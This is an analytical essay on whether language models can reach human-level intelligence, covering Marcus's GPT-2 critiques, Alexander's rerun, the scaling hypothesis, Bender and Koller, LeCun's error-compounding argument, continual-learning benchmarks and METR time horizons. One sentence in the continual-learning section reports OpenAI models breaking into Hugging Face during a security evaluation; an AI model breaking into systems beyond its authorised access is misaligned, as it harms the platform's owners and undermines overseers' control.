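Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who later co-wrote the reply to Chen and colleagues, made the most detailed early case against GPT-2 in January 2020. His article in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, praised the model's fluency, its ability to stay on topic and its handling of typing errors. When he typed that he had grown up in Athens and ended the prompt with "fluent", GPT-2 continued with "Greek", though nobody had given it a table of cities and languages. It also gave the right languages for Rome and Shanghai. But it was right for only one of five less obvious places, and for Hamburg it answered "English".

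GPT-2 also made mistakes about simple situations. It gave five as the total for two trophies plus another, and 24 as the total for one cookie on each of four plates. It got about 20.6% right on a small benchmark that Marcus had presented the month before.

Marcus was arguing against Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who had told *The New Yorker* that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that "prediction does not equal understanding". He argued that people constantly understand sentences they could not have predicted, such as Shakespeare's comparison of a person to a summer's day. He also argued that predicting that a number will follow the words "the total number is" differs from keeping track of the trophies. He saw GPT-2 as an enormous experiment to test whether a system with almost no built-in knowledge could learn about the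 world from data alone. He thought that "so far it has failed" and that it was time to invest in different approaches.

This was correct about GPT-2, and the scores in OpenAI's paper support it. Mitchell had come to a similar view two months earlier, on better evidence than a handful of prompts. She described a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", "they" means the lions, but if the last word is "meaty", it means the zebras. GPT-2 got about 70% of these right, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI noticed that some questions contained giveaways, since "lions" appears near "predators" far more often than "zebras" does. On a new set without giveaways, GPT-2 got 51%.

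Mitchell concluded that GPT-2 had "no world models whatsoever", meaning no internal picture of how things behave that it could use to simulate a situation. This conclusion is a little stronger than the result supports, because a model might have partial knowledge that it can't use reliably. The score is also poor evidence that the method is limited, since GPT-4 answered most of the harder questions correctly in 2023.

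A commenter on *Implications of GPT-2* had the same difficulty thinking of a test. The commenter was at first fairly sure that GPT-2 could not sort the list 3, 1, 2, 2. But web pages probably contain "2,3" more often than "3,2", so the model might give the right answer without being able to sort. The commenter switched to finding the median of five small numbers and predicted that GPT-2 would fail at least a fifth of the time. Today's leading models can find such medians easily, but the prediction was still a good one because it specified a task and a failure rate.

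### Alexander's rerun

In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander took nine of Marcus's prompts that GPT-2 had failed and typed them, word for word, into a later version of GPT-3. He had just agreed to a bet with a reader about whether image generators would soon stop making silly mistakes, and he used the prompts to explain his optimism. OpenAI might have trained the new model on Marcus's examples, so he also tried a similar question each time.

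| Start of the text | GPT-2's continuation | The later GPT-3's continuation | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another; the total is | Five | Three | Right |
| Four plates with one cookie on each; the total is | 24 | 4 | Right |
| I left my keys at a pub and went home; they are now | "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere" | "in my purse" | Wrong |
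| A bottle breaks and all the water comes out, leaving | Six to eight drops of beer | About a third of a litre of water | Wrong |
| If you drink hydrochloric acid by the bottle, you will probably | Get sick of it fast | Die | Right |
| If you drop an anvil on your foot, it will | Tend to cramp up | Tend to bleed | Unclear |
| I grew up in Mykonos and speak fluent | Creole | Greek | Right |
| I grew up in Trenton and speak fluent | Spanish | Spanish | Unclear |
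| I grew up in Hamburg and speak fluent | English | German | Right |

That made five to seven out of nine, depending on how strictly one marks. Alexander then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, taken from an August 2020 article by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In one, a dinner party host has to get a table through a doorway that is too narrow. The original GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half, while the later version's answer was to take the legs off the table. Alexander counted four clear successes and gave half a mark for the answer about a lawyer who considers going to court in a bathing suit, for a total of 4.5 out of 6.

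This is the most direct test anyone made of the claim that the failures Marcus found would disappear in larger models, but it used only fifteen prompts, and Alexander marked all the answers himself, knowing which model had produced them.

The wording of the prompts was also a problem. Alexander thought that "My keys are now" suggests the keys have moved, so "in my purse" is a sensible continuation. When he asked directly where the keys were, the model's answer was the table in the bar. Similarly, an American who mentions being fluent in a language probably doesn't mean English. When Alexander rephrased the Trenton prompt to ask for a person's likely first language, the model's answer was English. These points are reasonable, but he gave the newer model second attempts that GPT-2 never had.

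In the July 2021 draft *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist points out that a prompt tests both whether a model can do a task and whether it can guess which task the questioner has in mind. Larger models get better at both. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning from GPT-2 to GPT-3 may therefore have been better guessing about what Marcus wanted, and some of GPT-2's failures may have made it look less capable than it was.

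Davis also noticed that Alexander retested only the prompts that the older models had failed, so the test could show where the newer model had improved but not where it had become worse. Chance can also make the newer model look more improved than it is. Suppose a model's answers vary from one try to the next, as GPT-2's did, and it answers such questions correctly a fifth of the time. If you collect nine of its failures and run the *same* model again, it will get about two of them right on average, without having improved.

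It would get five or more right only about 2% of the time, though, so luck is unlikely to explain Alexander's first result. Luck could explain more of the second, because we don't know how often the original GPT-3 would have succeeded on another try. Davis later ran the full set of questions from the 2020 article on the newer model and found a much more modest improvement. The model gave fewer absurd answers and avoided some old mistakes, but it got some things wrong that its predecessor had got right.

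### What survives of Marcus's argument

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), his reply to Alexander, Marcus accepted that the models were improving and that some of his examples no longer worked. He argued that the general problems remained because the newer models had merely seen more and longer sequences of words. Davis had just found a new failure on his first attempt. When asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, GPT-3 answered nine months, with the explanation that a new cow takes that long to be born. Marcus offered Alexander a bet that he and Davis would find lots of similar failures within a day if they had unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

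Marcus and Alexander both expected the next model to be better and still make silly mistakes, but they disagreed about what the mistakes showed. Marcus thought the models lacked an ability that more text would never supply. Alexander thought a smaller and worse version of a good reasoner would make just this kind of mistake.

Marcus still has a point about reliability, since the best models make mistakes that an ordinary adult would not. But the bet was a weak test of it, because two ingenious people with a whole day could find lots of reasoning failures in almost anyone. A stronger test would fix a set of new questions beforehand and compare the number of errors the model makes with the number ordinary people make. On understanding, Marcus described the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as "zero qualitative change". That view has become very hard to defend, because GPT-2 could not add one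 trophy to two, and AI systems have since proved famous conjectures.

Marcus could reply that these are no longer the systems he was criticising. He made an exception for language models combined with symbolic programs, which manipulate explicit facts and rules. Present models often work with calculators, code and proof checkers, so the reply is partly fair. But they are still built around a neural network that learned mostly by predicting text, which Marcus thought was a rotten foundation.

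His claim about understanding is harder to test. He held that the models have no genuine picture of the world and that their improvement is "richer parroting" of larger collections of text. On that view, a right answer, even to a hard question, never counts against him. Alexander accepted this logic. If someone fixed a particular mistake in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, nobody would have to conclude that it was now intelligent. But if no answer could show that a model understands, a lack of understanding gives us no reason to expect its answers to stop improving.

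The examples therefore turned out not to be signs of a lasting barrier, and it was premature to call the experiment "failed," even with "so far" in front of it. Neither the prompts nor Alexander's rerun could settle whether prediction can amount to understanding.

### The scaling hypothesis

In February 2019, Alexander had already called GPT-2 a step towards general intelligence. He reasoned that intelligence might consist largely of prediction, so a machine that got better at predicting text could become more intelligent in general. His claims about what GPT-2 could already do were modest. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* he compared its output to dreams, and in a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2019), he rated the best AI of the time at about the level of "a brain running at 5% capacity".

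Alexander would have been wrong if GPT-2's successors had stalled and a quite different technique had produced today's broad systems. Instead, today's leading models descend from the same approach as GPT-2. But "step towards" is a modest claim. It could be true however many steps remain, whether or not they are all of the same kind, and even if intelligence turns out to involve much more than prediction.

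After GPT-3 appeared, the pseudonymous writer Gwern made the bolder claim, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), that once researchers have a network design that works well at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks on more data and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge by itself. This is the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, and Gwern attributed a weak form to DeepMind, which he thought expected to invent the parts of a mind one at a time before scaling them up.

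His argument centers on what a model has to learn to predict text better and better. He measures its error in bits per character, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to determine the next character. A program that guesses blindly has an error of 8 bits, while people have an error of about 0.7. Learning which letters are common brings a model's error down to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines.

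Each further improvement in prediction is smaller but requires a model to learn something deeper. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that has not learned which pronouns go with which names would give "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit of prediction error. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is only about 0.014 bits per character. This barely changes the average, but any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Learning to track whether a character is still alive, or that ice cream left in a freezer will not melt, reduces the average error even less. Gwern concluded that a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to have learned all of this, and that it would then be hard to deny that it understood.

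He admitted that the argument shows only that a *perfect* enough predictor would be intelligent, not that anyone could build one. There might not be enough text in the world, the networks might have to be impossibly large, or they might go on memorising facts without ever learning to reason. Gwern had never found the argument convincing by itself. GPT-3 changed his mind. It was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and kept improving at the predicted rate, when he had expected the gains to be slowing by then. It could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do.

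By Gwern's account, most researchers were unimpressed. Many thought it absurd to spend a hundred times more on a larger model, and he complained that they were openly disdainful of the idea. In November 2019, Mitchell had asked whether more layers and better data could produce a computer that converses like the one in *Star Trek*, with no real understanding. "I would bet against this," she wrote. She would have lost that bet as far as conversation goes, though she could still say that developers needed more than layers and data, because they also trained the models on human judgements of their answers.

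Gwern's technical forecasts have been largely accurate. He expected models 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, and asked whether people would soon be discussing systems that learned from text, images and video and were then trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, such as coding. An editor's note from October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." But he was wrong about how people would react. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race.

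The strong hypothesis is still open. To refute it, researchers would have to find that larger models stop improving well short of general intelligence even with enough data, and so far they haven't. But besides enlarging GPT-3, developers added reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning and tools, so the success of present models doesn't show that predicting text would have been enough. Their success fits better with a looser version of the hypothesis, in which simple methods, including reinforcement learning, work at a large enough scale.

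### Whether larger models would be any smarter

The best early objection to the scaling hypothesis came from nostalgebraist, who accepted most of it. The same July 2021 draft agreed that larger models would keep predicting text better, that developers would therefore build them, and that a perfect predictor would have most human abilities. The disagreement was about how quickly abilities would improve with scale. The trend matters a great deal if a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times more computing power, but not at all if it takes a trillion times more, or if the interesting abilities all appear only in the last tiny fraction of a bit of prediction error.

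Nostalgebraist thought the gains had been small so far. On most tasks, GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task separately. The examples might not have been teaching GPT-3 anything. Experiments by another writer, janus, suggested that when GPT-3 translated from French, they mainly served to identify the task as translation. Nostalgebraist had also read tens of thousands of samples from models of different sizes, and found that the larger ones made sense for longer but then broke down just as badly. One GPT-3 sample began as an accurate encyclopedia article about a Harry Potter film, then described Dumbledore dying and returning without explanation, and ended with a cheerful review.

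The draft therefore predicted that future models would be very useful, but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. Their text would sound more like abstract reasoning, but the draft predicted that "little will come of it".

When nostalgebraist published the draft in November 2021, it came with a preface warning that nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed all of its claims. In an added note, nostalgebraist withdrew the statement that nobody knew how to measure what these models could really do, because researchers had found a better way to draw out their abilities. Another note concerned the claim that abilities nearly always grow gradually. Early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, included tasks on which models had improved suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

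The central prediction, which the preface didn't single out, has turned out to be wrong about the models people built. Abstract reasoning is now among their greatest strengths, and mathematicians use the results. The prediction may have been less wrong about the models nostalgebraist had in mind, which were larger copies of GPT-3 trained only to predict text. Developers began training models specifically to reason before anyone found out how capable those would become.

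## Arguments that language models cannot get there

Marcus's prompts exposed weaknesses in one model, and later models overcame most of them. Other critics argue more broadly, from how language models work, that no system of this kind will reach human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence. If any of these arguments is sound, language models will fall short however fast their test scores rise.

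People who say language models "cannot" reach superintelligence may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that it is impossible however much text and computing power developers use. A weaker claim is that it requires a new idea, which might take thirty years or a few months to find. Another is that the present method would work but cost more than anyone will pay, though computing prices tend to fall. Readers can easily take an argument for one of the weaker claims as support for the strongest.

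### Meaning cannot come from text alone

The best-known impossibility argument is by the linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). It runs roughly as follows:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, mainly what a speaker wants to convey by using it.
2. A language model's training data consists only of expressions.
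3. Nobody can learn a relation between two things from examples of only one of them.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It manages small talk well, but then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say a lot. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon, and the octopus cannot help. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem,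 it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

The best reply is to deny the third premise. People mostly write about the world, so the relations between words reflect relations between things. A learner with enough text could work out that coconuts are hard and heavy and that rope frays, and could suggest a better catapult without ever having seen a coconut or a rope. A language model also has far more text to learn from than the octopus, which has only overheard two people chatting. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people keep finding new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. That doesn't follow, because a short rule can cover infinitely many cases, as when a child who has learned to add can do sums she has never seen.

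Their argument about how learning gets started is stronger. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, because every definition leads only to more definitions. A system given only text might similarly learn elaborate relations among words without connecting any of them to things outside the text. If meaning is that connection, as their first premise holds, such a system lacks meaning.

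As with Maudlin's look-up table, though, this matters for superintelligence only if it makes the system perform badly. Bender and Koller predicted that it would in any sufficiently sensitive test. That prediction has held up poorly. Present models give usable advice about catapults and bears. In a debate that The Decoder reported, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind pointed out that models solve olympiad mathematics problems that were not in their training data, and that they seem to develop internal pathways for doing so which nobody programmed. Mathematics is admittedly a favourable case, since it requires little contact with the physical world.

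The argument also applies to fewer systems than its reputation suggests. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained *only* to predict text. One of their examples is a model that learns from all the Java code on the website GitHub but is never shown what any program does when it runs. They agree that the model could conceivably learn what the code means if it also had examples of inputs and outputs, and that a model might learn what English means from text paired with photos. Developers now train their leading models on images and the results of running code as well as on text. So even if the impossibility claim is true, it applies to a kind of system that few developers are still trying to improve.

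### Errors compound

Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a shorter and more mathematical argument. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose that:

1. each token has the same small probability *e* of taking the answer off track;
2. the errors are independent of each other;
3. an answer that has gone off track never gets back.

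If each token independently has a probability *e* of making an answer wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) concluded that auto-regressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He repeated this conclusion in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

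The algebra is correct, and the same formula applies to an agent if we count actions instead of tokens. If each action has a 1% chance of going wrong and the agent never corrects its errors, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 actions correctly and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000.

Now suppose the agent catches and repairs 99% of its errors. Only one step in 10,000 then does lasting damage, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises to about 90%:

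| Steps | No repair | 90% of errors repaired | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% | 37% |

The decline is still exponential, but every tenfold cut in lasting errors allows tasks ten times as long.

Agents most clearly violate the assumption that errors are never repaired. An agent that writes a faulty program runs it, gets an error message and tries again. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, instead models a system that moves back and forth between being on and off track. If it leaves the track with probability *e* at each step and returns with probability *r*, then in the long run it is on track a fraction *r*/(*r* + *e*) of the time. With *e* at 1% and *r* at 50%, that is about 98%, however long the task. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis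 to test. It fits work that the agent can keep correcting until the end, such as a program, better than actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

The errors are not independent either, which can help or hurt. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. Suppose errors cluster, so that an agent goes wrong on 10% of steps in a tenth of its tasks and never in the others. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes at least 90% of its tasks, however long they are. But a model that has misunderstood an assignment will probably misunderstand it again when it checks its work, so the errors that remain are the ones it is worst at catching.

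Compounding errors are therefore a problem wherever checking is hard, but they don't make long tasks impossible. By LeCun's formula, a model has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.7/*e* steps, or 70 steps when *e* is 1%. Halving the rate of lasting errors doubles that length, and agents have been completing longer and longer tasks. The argument is stronger as a claim that each further improvement might be expensive. LeCun also qualified his claim with "without a major redesign". If running a model in a loop with tests and error messages counts as a major redesign, then he was right that language models needed one, and developers have already made it.

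### Models do not keep learning

Someone who starts a new job is usually much better at it after six months. Critics argue that language models can't improve in this way:

1. To match skilled people at most jobs, a system has to learn lastingly from its own experience.
2. Developers fix a model's parameters when training ends, so using the model doesn't change it.
3. So a language model cannot match skilled people at most jobs.

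Riemer and Peter give the example of OpenAI's models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. The models were exactly the same afterwards, so they had learned nothing from the break-in.

The obvious reply is that a system can store what it learns outside the model. The software around an agent can save notes, past attempts and instructions for recurring tasks, and add them to the model's input when they are relevant. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a large test of this ability, formally defines a learner as a set of parameters and a stored state, and experience may change either or both. A system with fixed parameters can therefore still learn by updating its state. The conclusion follows only if notes are too poor a substitute for changing the model, which researchers can measure.

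*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest measurement of continual learning so far. It tests AI systems on sequences of related problems in six fields, including software engineering, forecasting disease outbreaks and poker. In one sequence, a system had to answer 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure labels, using as few queries as possible. A system that worked out the labels early could answer later questions faster. Halfway through, the database changed, and some of that knowledge went out of date.

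Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They calculated the gain from experience as a share of the largest possible gain. For example, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

The systems learned only a little. The largest gain, 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest possible memory, a full record of everything that had happened so far. More elaborate memory software mostly did worse and sometimes cost more. ACE, for example, gained 8.6% at about $63 per run, compared with Claude's $30. Mem0, another such program, did about as well as the full record when both used GPT-5.4. The systems often reached a wrong conclusion early and did not correct it despite feedback. In the disease studies, hardly any system learned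 anything.

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, is closer to ordinary work. More than fifty professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments from the same job. In one task, an agent has to compare an old processor design with its latest version, then use what it found to trace a bug, adapt the fixes, check their security and write a notice for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt.

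These low scores are hard to interpret. An agent fails an assignment if it misses any item on its checklist. The checklists average 27 items and are longer for later assignments. An agent that fails the first assignment automatically fails the other four. The test measures whether agents can do connected work, and a low score may have little to do with memory. The researchers would have to wipe the agents' memory between tasks and compare the results to isolate its effect, which they suggest but did not do.

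The software around the models did make a large difference. With the same six models, one agent program averaged 28% and another 17%. This is some evidence that developers can still improve how well agents learn from experience without changing the models.

Neither test used the strongest models of December 2026 or included systems that update their parameters as they work. Asawa and colleagues used sequences of at most 90 problems, which is much less than six months in a job. Researchers regard learning across tasks as an open problem. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which tests whether agents get better at AI research from one project to the next, lists four other benchmarks for such learning from 2025 and 2026, not counting the one by Asawa and colleagues.

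Continuing to train a model can erase what it learned earlier, because new changes to its parameters can overwrite old ones. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. Partial remedies include mixing old examples in with the new ones, or freezing the main network and training a small added part. Nobody has yet shown that these let a leading model learn steadily for months in a real job. Developers train new models every few months, but a new release won't have learned how a particular hospital schedules its nurses.

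The argument from lasting memory is the best of the four, as long as "cannot" means "cannot without a new idea", and even then a lot of careful engineering might be enough. A superintelligence would need lasting memory, but an AI system can prove a famous conjecture without it if everything it needs fits into a single project.

### Too much data and no model of the world

The last argument has two parts, which people often conflate. One is that language models need far more data than people do, which suggests that their way of learning is inferior. The other is that a model trained on text reads descriptions of the physical world but never experiences it, so it can't learn how the world works. By this argument, if human-level intelligence requires both efficient learning and an understanding of the physical world, language models will never have it.

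LeCun gave figures for the comparison in 2024. A typical large model had trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A person reading at that pace from birth to age twenty would get through less than a billion words, several thousand times fewer than the model trained on. Yet a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

But LeCun also calculated that a four-year-old has taken in more data than the model. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, some fifty times the volume of the model's text. So whether models need more data than people depends on whether we count words or bytes. If bytes are the right measure, models don't look inefficient, and their problem is that they were trained on the wrong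 kind of data.

Bytes are a doubtful measure, though. Most of what a child sees is almost identical to what it saw a moment earlier, so it contains much less information than the byte count suggests. Children who are blind from birth miss nearly all of this visual data, yet they learn to speak and reason. The figures show that people learn from a rich source missing from text, but they don't show that this source is necessary.

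The best reply to the argument about efficiency is that inefficient learning makes an ability more expensive to train but doesn't prevent a machine from acquiring it. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to master Go, far more than any human champion has played, and it still became the better player. A company also has to train a model only once to run any number of copies. Where data is plentiful or a computer can generate it, as with code and formal proofs, inefficiency at most adds expense. It is a more serious obstacle for abilities such as running a ten-year project, because nobody can collect a million examples of such projects.

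The claim about the physical world relies on the idea of a world model, the kind of internal picture that Mitchell thought GPT-2 lacked. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese overview of the debate, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that people carry small models of reality in their heads and try out actions on them before acting. 蒋 also reports a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes between two places but did very badly when it had to make a detour, presumably because it had learned what directions look like without learning a usable map.

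This is good evidence that a model can predict well without an accurate picture of the world, which is a problem for Gwern's argument that better prediction eventually requires understanding. It is weaker evidence about today's leading models, which learn from far more than taxi directions. The argument also relies on a vague term, "world model." Mitchell, whom 蒋 quotes, complains that the term has come to stand for everything present AI lacks, and that nobody knows what such a model should contain or whether it would produce general intelligence.

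LeCun has proposed a specific alternative. He told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). The company is building world models with a design LeCun calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that tries to predict a video in full detail wastes most of its effort on details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A JEPA first turns what it observes into an abstract summary, a list of numbers, and then predicts only the summary of what comes next. Training has to prevent the network from giving every input the same summary, which would make its predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

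The system would plan by predicting where different sequences of actions lead and choosing the one that comes closest to its goal without breaking built-in safety rules. In LeCun's example of a trip from his New York office to Paris, a high-level model plans to get to an airport and catch a flight, and lower-level models plan how to reach the street and hail a taxi.

The results so far are encouraging but modest. LeCun's slides include DINOv2, an image model from the same broad family. It learned to summarise pictures so well that a simple classifier using its summaries correctly labelled 86.5% of images in a standard test. In May 2026, preprints from LeCun's circle supported the choice to predict summaries but showed that current models remain brittle, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes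 a newer world model that LeCun helped develop. It can adjust during planning when a robot meets something unexpected, such as an object lighter than it should be. That would also address the lack of learning after training. But these are parts of a system, mostly for vision and robotics, and the programme has not yet produced anything that rivals language models at general mental work. Until it does, we can't tell whether language models lack something essential or LeCun has found a different way to get similar abilities.

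### Whether agents are still what the critics meant

Developers now train their leading models by reinforcement learning as well as text prediction, and run them as agents with tools and stored notes. Bender and Koller define a language model in a way that excludes such systems, so their argument doesn't cover them. LeCun's formula applies to them only where they can't check their work. The arguments about lasting learning still apply, because neither reinforcement learning nor tools change a model's parameters while it is in use. The arguments about the physical world do too, because most of the training still takes place on a computer.

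Additions to language models have weakened several objections that LeCun raised in a 2024 lecture. He said the models were not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as search engines and calculators. Agents now use such tools routinely, and mathematics has become one of their greatest strengths. He also objected that a model performs a fixed amount of computation between input and output, however hard the question. That is true of each token, but a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers can use more tokens on a harder one.

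LeCun could fairly reply that these additions show text prediction alone was not enough. But that doesn't support the claim that text prediction combined with them will fail.

A few critics make claims broad enough to cover any such addition. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that AGI cannot come from present kinds of neural network "regardless of scale", because they only approximate fixed functions and lack the structure that genuine understanding requires. But the argument is conceptual, and Bui names no task that these networks will always fail at. Like Marcus's claim about understanding, it therefore gives little reason to expect them to stop improving.

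The philosopher Dan Williams doubts that superintelligence is imminent, but he doesn't think any of the sceptical arguments is decisive. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026), he says they show at most that progress will be slower and more uneven than enthusiasts expect. This seems right about the arguments from errors and data, which are mostly about cost. But a missing idea could delay superintelligence by decades if nobody finds it. Even LeCun, who has done more than anyone to popularise the view that an idea is missing, has no doubt that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain.

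## What controlled tests show about present models

Researchers can measure how language models compare with people now, though it is hard to settle by argument whether models could ever match them. In a controlled test, models and people attempt the same tasks under similar rules, so the results are easier to interpret than an impressive anecdote or a few failed prompts.

The most influential test of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed rating models by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the models can complete. METR charts the results against the models' release dates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit this chart with helping to build support for slowing down AI development, including from the computer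 scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation estimates it:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
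2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task.
3. Each model, running as an agent, attempts every task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve is logistic, which means that it is S-shaped. It starts near certainty for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

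*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)))

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and *P* is one half. METR chooses the values of *h* and *b* that best match a model's successes and failures.

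Under the formula, halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by *e*<sup>*b*</sup>. For an invented model with a horizon of 8 hours and a slope *b* of 0.7, the odds double with each halving, since *e*<sup>0.7</sup> is almost exactly 2. They are 1 to 1 at 8 hours, 2 to 1 at 4 hours and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 2 hours. The model reaches 99% only when the task is about 5 minutes long.

| Time a skilled person needs | The invented model's chance of success |
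|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 16% |

### Why an eight-hour horizon is not a day's work

This model can't reliably do a day's work. It would fail half of all day-long tasks, and an employer who needed 99% reliability could trust it only with five-minute ones. Most working days consist of many smaller jobs. If the model had eight one-hour tasks and its chances on each were independent, it would complete all eight only about 40% of the time.

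In practice, an AI system's repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. When METR tested GPT-5, it put the model's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

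A success rate of 50% largely reflects which tasks a model can do. When a model fails a task once, it will usually fail it again. Users can therefore learn which jobs to hand over, but running a model hundreds of times will do little to overcome its weaknesses.

People fail these tasks too, so a model's 50% success rate shouldn't be compared with a perfect human record. METR could not get a valid human time for 29% of the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

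An eight-hour horizon refers to how long human professionals take to do a task, not how long the model works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's professionals also start each task without prior context, as a new employee or a freelancer would. An experienced employee who knew the project well would often need much less than eight hours for the same work.

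METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A task counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them. Debugging a complex system for a week counts as a long task because each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

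### The trend and the November 2026 update

The table gives time horizons for some well-known older models. All but the last come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a set of 228 tasks. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
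| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

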